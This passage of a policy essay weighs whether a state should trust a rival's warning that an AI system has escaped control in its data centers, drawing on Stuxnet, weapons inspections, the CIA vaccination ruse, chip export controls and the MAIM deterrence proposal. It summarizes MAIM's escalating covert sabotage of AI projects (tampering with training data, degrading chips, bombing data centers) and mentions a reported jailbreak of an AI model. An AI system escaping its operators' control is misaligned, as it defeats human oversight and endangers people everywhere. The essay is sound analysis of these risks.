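Iran could have checked part of the story, though. Langner notes that engineers could tell whether the computers they used for the reloading were clean by searching for a single file name, using only tools already on them. A warning that included the file name would have been useful even if Iran believed nothing else the caller said.

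### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iranian officials have extended their suspicion to the IAEA. In September 2012, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the IAEA's annual conference in Vienna that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, an enrichment plant built into a mountain. The next morning, he said, inspectors had asked to make an unannounced visit. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived a car bomb two years earlier, suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency.

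His evidence was the timing. Unannounced visits to Iran's enrichment plants were routine for the inspectors, so one could easily have fallen on the day after an explosion. The known facts about Stuxnet also give the charge little support. Albright and colleagues learned from officials close to the IAEA that Iran had never told the agency which devices controlled the speed of its centrifuges, and had never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify it. Whoever wrote Stuxnet knew which devices Iran used, and so probably had a source other than the inspectors.

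But the inspectors' honest work could have helped the attackers in a different way. A think tank in Washington used their published counts to estimate the damage, and the attackers could read the same reports.

Iran gained a stronger grievance in June 2025. On June 12, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. The board is therefore unlikely to have produced the finding as a pretext for the attack, and Israel could have timed its strikes to follow the vote without the agency's help. But from Tehran's perspective, an international safety body had condemned Iran a day before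 the bombing began.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. This complaint of bias is weaker than the 2012 charge that saboteurs were working inside the agency.

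That November, the IAEA (2025) announced that its staff had resumed inspections at many of the sites that the strikes had missed. The agency's board then passed another resolution demanding full access, and Iran told the agency that their September inspection agreement was over, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In late 2025, Mohammad Eslami, who now runs Iran's nuclear program, demanded that the agency first define rules for inspecting a site after a military attack. He said that it should either condemn attacks on facilities under its supervision or state openly that they are permitted, according to TRT World's *Iran rejects inspections of bombed nuclear sites until IAEA sets 'post-war conditions'*.

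A second war began on February 28, 2026, and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In September, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran's ambassador to the agency called the resolution a "political tool," according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The four Western governments behind the resolution had praised the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a statement delivered by Farrey (2026).

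By mid-November 2026, inspectors had visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr but none of the bombed enrichment sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling." A few days earlier, Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, had said that the request to see the damaged sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry." Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* adds that the American military had offered $20 million that month for information on Iran's nuclear program.

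Even if Gharibabadi is wrong about the agency's motives, he could be right about the consequences. Inspectors who come to count uranium will also see which halls collapsed. If their findings reach Washington, they will help the people who plan the next strike. A suspension would create the same problem for B by revealing information that could help an attacker, whatever A's reasons for asking for it.

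Iran also has a motive for keeping inspectors out. Before the June 2025 strikes, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, and it has not accounted for this stock since. Iran would raise the same objections to inspections whether it wanted to hide the material or sincerely feared spies.

Refusal hurts B even if its fear is sincere. The IAEA reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If B turned away everyone who wanted to look for an escaped AI system, it would likewise lose its best way to show that it had none.

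### The inspections in Iraq

Iraq made similar accusations against UN inspectors in the 1990s, and they turned out to be partly true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few resources of its own and relied on governments to lend it experts, equipment and intelligence. Iraq complained repeatedly that some inspectors were American spies. Western governments mostly treated these complaints as an excuse for obstruction, and Iraq did often use them that way.

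In January 1999, American officials admitted to reporters that the United States had spied on Iraq under cover of the UN weapons inspections. That March, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the UN commission's knowledge. The commission had cameras at suspect sites and relay stations that sent the pictures to Baghdad. Hidden antennas in those stations could intercept military communications.

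The commission destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and its cameras did monitor the sites they were meant to monitor. But one of its members also used this work for spying and hid that from the commission. Iraq would therefore have been wrong to conclude that the inspections were only a pretext, or to accept the assurance that they had nothing to do with spying.

The commission's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and never went back. A new body replaced the commission, but its inspectors could not enter until November 2002. The bombing and the dispute over sanctions would probably have kept inspectors out for some time anyway, so the spying explains only part of this gap. The spying more clearly influenced the design of the new body, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

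### The vaccination ruse in Pakistan

The second proven case lets us estimate the harm such a discovery does. In 2011, the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign there, hoping to get DNA from the people inside. He apparently failed to get it. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Pakistani public learned of the ruse in July.

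The vaccine seems to have been genuine, although the team reportedly left the first neighborhood without giving the follow-up doses. The Taliban had been campaigning against vaccination since the early 2000s. According to a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, the involvement of Pakistani doctors in espionage gave the Taliban's claims a credibility they had lacked.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the effect on childhood vaccination. They couldn't simply compare rates before and after July 2011, because many other things change in a country over such a period. They therefore used a household survey to make two comparisons at once. One was between children born before and after the disclosure. The other was between districts where Islamist parties had more support and districts where they had less, since parents in the former were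 more likely to believe the Taliban. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in high-support districts) − (change in low-support districts)

In a made-up example, vaccination falls from 70 to 50 percent of children in a high-support district, a drop of 20 points, and from 70 to 65 percent in a low-support one, a drop of 5 points. The method attributes the 15-point difference, about a fifth of the original rate, to the disclosure and the propaganda that followed it. This assumes that both districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

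Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent. An earlier version of the paper reported a decline of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, a measure of how far districts typically differ from the average. The published range probably compares districts with a wider gap in support, so the two results need not conflict. Vaccination rates fell more among girls than boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

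This is strong evidence that exposing a cover can damage honest work, with two qualifications. The method subtracts any decline that both kinds of district shared, so it understates the harm if parents all over Pakistan became more wary. The estimate also combines the effects of the ruse and the Taliban's use of it, so the same disclosure might have done much less damage in a country where nobody was already campaigning against vaccines. In an article for the University of Warwick, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that groups intent on spreading mistrust can magnify the effect of such events.

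Emergency AI warnings would have opponents of that kind from the start. If one government caught another faking a warning, politicians and companies that wanted to keep data centers running would cite the case for years. The victims would include people a later, honest warning could have protected, just as Pakistani children suffered for an operation they had nothing to do with.

That prospect gives A some reason not to fake a warning, but the CIA had a similar reason and still used a vaccination program as cover. In 2014, the White House told the deans of American public health schools that the agency no longer did this. People outside the American government, including parents in Pakistan, cannot easily check that promise.

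### From these cases to a suspension request

We can't tell from these cases how often states use protective work as cover, because we know about them only because someone exposed them. Other operations may have gone undetected, which would make the practice more common than the record suggests. But vaccination teams and inspectors also do a great deal of honest work that draws no investigation. To estimate how likely such work is to be a cover, we would have to count the honest cases too.

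The cases also differ from a suspension request in the purpose of the cover. In Iraq and Pakistan, American agencies used cover to get access and gather information. At Natanz, the attackers damaged machinery without using a cover story or sending a warning. Warning Iran about trouble in its controllers would have led engineers to inspect the equipment under attack. A state that tells a rival to examine its data centers likewise risks exposing any malware it has planted there. The case for suspicion therefore depends on combining the deception used in Iraq and Pakistan with the damage done at Natanz. States may well be willing to combine them, but these examples don't show a government doing it.

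The difference is smaller if A has planted nothing in B's data centers and only wants them off for three days. Then a search by B's engineers would find no sabotage. Stuxnet helps little in judging such a false warning, because the attackers needed the machines to keep running.

In both proven cases of cover, the work was also real. The inspectors in Iraq were destroying weapons, and the vaccine in Pakistan apparently worked. If these cases resemble any of the four possible senders of A's message, it is the opportunistic one. They give an official reason to ask what else A would gain if B complied, but not to ignore the warning.

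These cases also suggest that B should be most careful if A offers to send technicians, or a program that finds and deletes the escaped system. The American agencies needed to get people or equipment close to the target, and Stuxnet reached Natanz on the laptops and USB sticks of contractors the plant trusted. A warning alone would resemble these cases much less. B could decline the technicians and the program and still use a list of addresses or a file's digital fingerprint, which its own engineers can check on its own machines.

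This would be slower, and B's engineers might miss something that A's would have found. Bringing in a neutral organization would not fully solve the problem either. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and their commission did not know what the Americans had hidden in its relay stations.

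## The case for suspicion: plans and tools for disabling a rival's AI

The sabotage at Natanz and the spying in Iraq and Pakistan were secret, but some proposals for disabling a rival's AI are public. The best known is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time. They wrote as private citizens, and no government appears to have adopted their proposal.

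"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would also have grounds for sabotage if the state were losing control of its AI. So if state A tells state B that an AI system in B's data centers is out of control, A is also giving a reason to attack those data centers.

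### Why states would sabotage each other

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear forces. They worry most about reaching it through an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

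Rivals have reason to fear such a project whether it goes well or badly. If the developers keep control, their government may use the AI to dominate everyone else. If they lose control, the AI may threaten every country. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before they find out which will happen. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, so Chinese officials would have a precedent for taking this possibility seriously.

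The paper describes an escalating series of attacks. First, spies read the developers' messages to find out what to target. Insiders might then tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this stage to Stuxnet. Training runs vary even when nobody interferes, so engineers could mistake the damage for bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker might openly hack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

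Suppose A believes that B is losing control of its most advanced system. A could attack at once, but A would lose little by first asking B to suspend the system, and a refusal would make a later attack easier to justify. B therefore has to consider that even a polite request may be an ultimatum.

MAIM only partly fits the hypothetical case, because it is meant for a project that B is running. The system in A's warning has already escaped and may have come from one of A's own labs. If A admits that it did, the warning looks much less like a justification for attacking B.

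### How the threat is meant to stay stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage and how far it might go, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They recommend developing better cyberattacks, which would make bombing unnecessary, and building data centers far from cities in case bombing happens anyway. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, since even a rumor of fortification could make rivals think a bid for dominance had begun.

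Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI programs will eventually inspect sites and report only whether they comply, without revealing secrets. They also mention "joint off-switches," which would have B agree to a shutdown procedure before the crisis, so that B has less need to judge A's motives during it.

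Several of these measures would require B to leave its data centers exposed and open them to inspectors from a state that has said it might attack them. Hendrycks and colleagues say openly that a state's leverage to demand inspections comes from the threat of sabotage. A government that already suspects that safety inspections are a cover for espionage, as Iran's does, would find these measures hard to accept.

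### The critics

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and prepare to sabotage what is really a national cloud computing program. They could also miss a real breakthrough, because progress depends on better methods as well as more chips. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from two American administrations said it surprised them. If a breakthrough could come within days, a frightened government might feel unable to wait for better intelligence. Each side might attack because it expected the other to. A government could also base an emergency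 AI warning on equally poor intelligence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in almost every respect. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. Sabotage might also fail, because the target can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. The target might also retaliate, and in 2018 the United States declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

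Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal. They also doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival, because a state that halts its own AI development loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. The rival might as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

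With a 72-hour suspension, B loses three days instead of its whole program. If B thinks refusing could bring an attack, complying looks like a small sacrifice. A false warning is therefore more useful to a sender who can make threats, and B has a reason to find out what A will do after the 72 hours.

Two of the RAND researchers have since worked on alternatives that rely on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry harder to disrupt. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A country whose AI industry could survive an attack would also risk less by acting on a warning that might be false.

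### The reply to the critics

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Rivals would spy on each other and might panic anyway. Known rules and inspections would at least make mistakes less likely.

MAIM's proponents also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. It doesn't require attribution either, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

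Hendrycks and Khoja propose one clear limit, a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without people. They say that under most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond between that point and superintelligence. They think some vagueness about other limits is useful. The United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to prompt a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down its power grid.

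The reply is persuasive about the differences from nuclear deterrence, but less so about Arnold's worry over false alarms. Even if the race is to blame for poor intelligence, acting on that intelligence is no safer. The power grid is also an easier case, because everyone notices a blackout, while a rival may not be able to tell who or what is designing the next model inside a lab.

Parts of the reply are alarming for B. If anonymous sabotage can deter, B has to wonder whether every unexplained fault in its data centers is sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that a state that fortifies its AI projects and refuses to negotiate or allow scrutiny, even after limited sabotage, gives its opponents "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." B might refuse only because it thinks the warning is a trick, but A could take the refusal as proof of hostility.

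They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on its data centers, because that is already their job. This is a reasonable guess, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite no actual plan. B would be sensible to assume that A has prepared such attacks, but B can't infer from this whether A intends to carry one out.

### Chip export controls

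The United States already holds back China's AI openly through export controls. Since 2022, American companies have needed a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department can refuse to grant one.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the export controls on certain chips. The bureau, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export these chips to China, but it now reviews each application case by case. The change suggests that slowing China is not the government's only aim.

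In November, it tightened them again with the license requirement for data centers that supply computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Chinese companies had been using American chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing them into China. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the requirement applies above the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what the leading developers use. Most advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them.

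The rule came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). He was back in his job by the end of the month, according to The News International's *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026).

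The restrictions took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That day, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the restrictions, sat beside Trump. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week.

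Bessent also negotiated the incident channel for the United States. If Washington uses it to ask China to switch off data centers, the request could come from officials who have worked to deny China chips, though that alone wouldn't make it dishonest.

### Location checks and the accusation against Nvidia

Export controls don't affect chips that a rival already has. Hendrycks and colleagues propose features that could, mainly to stop smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states. One is a location check. A chip exchanges signals with computers at known places, and the delay shows how far away it could be:

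Greatest possible distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives two milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Several such measurements can place it within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country.

A location check only shows the seller where a chip is. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe chips that disable themselves in a forbidden country, and chips that need regular permission from the supplier to keep working. Withholding permission would stop the second kind remotely, which amounts to a kill switch even if the buyer knows about it. A backdoor differs in that it gives access to a device without the buyer's knowledge.

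On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export limits. Washington had just agreed to let sales to China resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American experts had described remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and its chief security officer later wrote that they had no kill switches either.

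The regulator's suspicion had some basis. That May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. But the bill only proposed adding a feature, which isn't evidence that Nvidia had already hidden one in the H20. Beijing also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips.

Nvidia's denial covered its chips as they were at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues write that suppliers could add the features they describe through a firmware update, which changes a chip's basic software but not its hardware. A Chinese buyer could therefore believe Nvidia in 2025 and still worry about later updates.

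Tracking has come closer to happening since then. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, recalled that Nvidia representatives' private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review. By mid-November, the Senate was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation.

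On November 30, Nvidia publicly announced that it would require some data centers outside the United States to run a tool that verifies which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results will be available for Commerce Department audits. The requirement gives China more reason to expect tracking, but it doesn't support the claim about a remote shutdown, because the report describes a way to check chips, not to disable them.

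If A believed its own warning and could switch off B's chips remotely, it might do so without asking. A's request for a suspension is therefore some evidence that it has no such switch, or that it would rather not reveal one.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models worked much faster than an export control on chips. The Commerce Department issued it three days after Anthropic released one of those models, Fable 5, and applied it even to foreigners in the United States. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from its other customers quickly enough, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone within hours. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* notes that Washington needed only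 a letter, not a new law or court case.

The government's stated reason was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and that this did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The White House also said the model had reached a foreign entity tied to the Chinese government, but a source close to Anthropic disputed this.

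Anthropic was in a position somewhat like B's. A government told it that an AI system was dangerous, offered little evidence and wanted the system shut off quickly. The government may also have had an ulterior motive, since the administration had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But that dispute had seemed to be easing, and one of the warnings behind the order came from the head of Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, which had little to gain from hurting it.

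If the order was a mistake, officials most likely overreacted to a real flaw. A government that shuts down one of its own country's leading products on thin evidence might also ask a rival to shut down its data centers on thin evidence, and sincerely believe it was right.

The order shows how quickly Washington can act, but it could not have stopped a Chinese model running on chips in China. Allies that rely on American models are more vulnerable to such an order. In Canada, where provinces are trying to attract American data center companies, the fund manager Graeme Harrison said the order would discourage investors from building the largest training sites outside the United States.

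### What a receiver can infer

American officials and companies say openly that they want to stay ahead of China in AI, so China would have reason to suspect that an American warning was meant to slow it down. But the United States would want to stay ahead even if the warning were true. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to be wary of American warnings in general, but they can't determine from this motive whether a particular warning is false.

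It helps to compare a suspension request with the other ways in which A might hold B back.

| Means | Can it stop chips B already has? | Does B have to cooperate? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | No | No | Until A lifts them |
| Order cutting off access to A's models | No | No | Until A lifts it |
| Chips that need A's permission to run | Yes, if they have this feature | No | Until A restores permission |
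| Covert sabotage | Yes | No | Until B repairs the damage |
| Suspension request | Yes | Yes | 72 hours, unless extended |

If A only wants to slow B down, a false warning is a poor way to do it. It depends on B's consent and deprives B of less than one percent of a year's computing power. If B discovers the lie, it may ignore A in a real emergency. Export controls can last for years and require no deception. When the US government learned that Chinese companies were getting around its controls, it wrote a stricter rule.

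This argument is weaker if B makes many of its own chips or has already stockpiled foreign ones, because export controls do little about those. It also doesn't apply if A wants something other than delay that export controls can't provide, such as a look at how B shuts down its data centers, three days in which B has fewer defenses, or an excuse for an attack. B should worry less about the lost computing time and more about anything in the request that would serve these other purposes, such as a demand for access to the sites or a threat of consequences if B refuses.

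An honest sender could also be more dangerous to B than a lying one. If B refuses, a liar loses a chance to gain an advantage but knows that no system has escaped. A government that believes its own warning may think its survival is at stake, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resort to sabotage in that situation. Even if B suspects a trick and keeps its data centers running, it has good reason to search them and tell A what it finds, since this would give a frightened government some reason to wait.

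## The case against suspicion: true warnings from rivals that were dismissed

Governments have sometimes dismissed a rival's warning and then suffered the attack it described. People who think suspicion is usually a mistake base their argument on these cases. They accept that a rival's word deserves less weight than a friend's, since a rival has more reason to lie. But they argue that governments discount such warnings more than the evidence justifies, largely because of who sent them, and that people have died as a result. If they are right, B's officials should expect their first reaction to A's message to be too hostile, and should correct for it.

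In 1941, Stalin dismissed British warnings of a German invasion, partly because he suspected that Britain wanted to draw the Soviet Union into the war. His mistake suggests that anyone who receives a warning from a rival should judge whether the danger is real separately from what the rival hopes to gain.

### Stalin and the British warnings of 1941

In the spring of 1941, the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany, and Britain was fighting Germany with no other great power as an ally. British codebreakers read German orders sending three armored divisions from Romania to southern Poland, close to Soviet territory. Germany cancelled the move after a coup in Yugoslavia in late March. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, concluded that Hitler intended to attack the Soviet Union and had paused only to deal with Yugoslavia.

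Early in April, Churchill wrote Stalin a short message about the troop movements. To protect the codebreaking, he credited the information to a "trusted agent" and left Stalin to work out what it meant. The British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, doubted that the message would help and held it back for about two weeks. Just before delivering it, he gave the Soviet foreign ministry his own memorandum, in which he hinted that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. In May, Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland hoping to negotiate such a peace. Stalin could now suspect Britain of trying to push him into the war and of planning to leave him to fight it alone.

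In June 1941, British officials gave the Soviet ambassador in London detailed information about German deployments near the border. On June 14, Soviet newspapers carried an official statement that dismissed talk of a German attack as clumsy propaganda. Eight days later, Germany invaded with about three million soldiers. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground, and by the end of the year Germany had captured roughly three million Soviet soldiers. With an earlier alert, commanders could at least have dispersed their aircraft, though it would not have prevented all of these losses.

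Stalin was right about Britain's motive, since Churchill did want the Soviet Union in the war, but the warning was also true. Because Britain might have sent a similar message even if no attack was coming, Stalin had reason to give it little weight by itself, but no reason to think an attack less likely than before he read it. He needed evidence that Britain didn't control, and he had plenty, including German reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory and reports from his own spies.

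Stalin also rejected his own spies' reports, which complicates the case. Less than a week before the invasion, he scrawled an obscenity on a report from a Soviet source in the German air force and called the man a "disinformer." He believed that Hitler would not open a second front before defeating Britain, and he feared that mobilizing would provoke the war he wanted to avoid. German officials encouraged him by claiming that their troops were in the east to prepare for an invasion of Britain, out of range of British bombers. His distrust of Britain therefore explains only part of the mistake, since he gave Germany's false reassurance more credit than Britain's true warning.

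For months, British intelligence chiefs themselves thought that Germany was only pressing Moscow for concessions, and they didn't firmly conclude that it would attack until about ten days before it did. A fair-minded reader could have doubted Churchill's message in April, but had much less excuse by mid-June.

### Kerman and Moscow, 2024

The United States has a "duty to warn" policy of telling other governments about lethal threats it discovers. Bertrand reports in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* that the policy applies even to adversaries.

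On January 3, 2024, two suicide bombers attacked a ceremony in the Iranian city of Kerman for Qasem Soleimani, a general whom the United States had killed with a drone four years earlier. Associated Press' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) puts the death toll at 95 and quotes an anonymous American official who said that Washington had privately warned Iran about ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State.

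The Iran Times (2024) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the American warning about the ISIS attack in Kerman was early enough, and specific enough about the location, that Iran might have used it to stop the attack. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) adds that the warning arrived more than a week ahead. But Iran denied the report of a warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024), and the evidence that it received one comes from American officials, whose government looks better if it did. If Iran was warned, it may have disbelieved the warning, or it may have believed it and failed to stop the attack. The Iran Times thought it possible that Iran had tried to act on the information. Kerman is therefore a weak example of a government that suffered because it distrusted a rival.

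On March 6, 2024, the CIA's station in Moscow privately warned Russian officials of a plot by ISIS-K, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials later said the warning had named a concert venue, Crocus City Hall, as a potential target. On March 7, the American embassy publicly advised people to avoid large gatherings for two days. On March 19, President Putin told his security chiefs that such statements resembled "outright blackmail" and were meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society," according to the Kremlin transcript quoted in The Hill's *Putin dismissed US warnings of extremist attacks in Moscow*. Three days later, gunmen stormed Crocus City Hall and killed 144 people in the deadliest attack in Russia in nearly 20 years, according to *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*.

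Wasielewski (2024), in *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack*, writes that Russia derided and ignored the US warning, but "ignored" is probably too strong. Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), said the information was "general" but that Russia had acted against "specific groups and specific individuals," according to the Kyiv Independent's *FSB chief claims US warning about terrorist attack in Russia was general*. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But a press report, *After terror attack, Russia sees U.S. role*, says American intelligence had also warned of an attack on a Moscow synagogue, and that the FSB announced a day later that it had stopped one. Russian officials may have used part of what the CIA told them even as their president prepared to denounce the warning.

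Putin complained about "provocative statements" by official Western bodies, which suggests that he meant the public alerts. He spoke ten days after the embassy's two-day period had passed without an attack, so the alert may have looked to him like a false alarm. If A announces its warning publicly, B's leaders may feel they have to reject it. If A says the danger will come within 72 hours and nothing happens, B may stop looking for the danger.

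The United States did not gain much trust from giving a true warning, either. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) describes claims that Ukraine had organized the Crocus City Hall massacre with Western help. In April, an American diplomat in Vienna spoke for a second time in one day to answer what she called "outrageous claims," according to the United States Mission to the OSCE's *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024). People may also ask how the sender of a warning knew the target in advance.

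### Why officials might discount too much

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation in a 1976 book, which *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, calls influential. Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. He didn't think this was irrational in itself, because nobody could make sense of ambiguous reports otherwise, and scientists do the same with odd results. People go wrong when they forget that they have done it. An official who thinks a rival is hostile interprets its warning as a trick, then counts the "trick" as further proof of hostility, and so is even less likely to believe the next warning.

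Ole Holsti, another political scientist, had described an extreme version in the 1960s, which he called the "inherent bad faith" model. He analyzed the public statements about the Soviet Union made by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. When Soviet behavior became less hostile, Dulles tended to attribute the change to weakness or failure, and he kept his low opinion of Soviet leaders. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

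If B's officials assume that any logs A sends are forged, and that A is hiding something if it sends none, no evidence can count against their suspicion. They could test themselves by writing down, before they open A's next message, what it would have to contain to change their minds. If they can't think of anything, they aren't assessing the warning.

A third explanation comes from an experiment. While Ronald Reagan was president, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The researchers attributed the same plan to different people.

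| Supposed author of the plan | Respondents who thought it favored the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90 percent |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80 percent |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader | 44 percent |

Approval was 10 points higher under Reagan's name than under the neutral analysts', and 36 points lower under Gorbachev's. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) called this tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it reactive devaluation. In a later study, Israelis rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when the researchers told them it was Palestinian.

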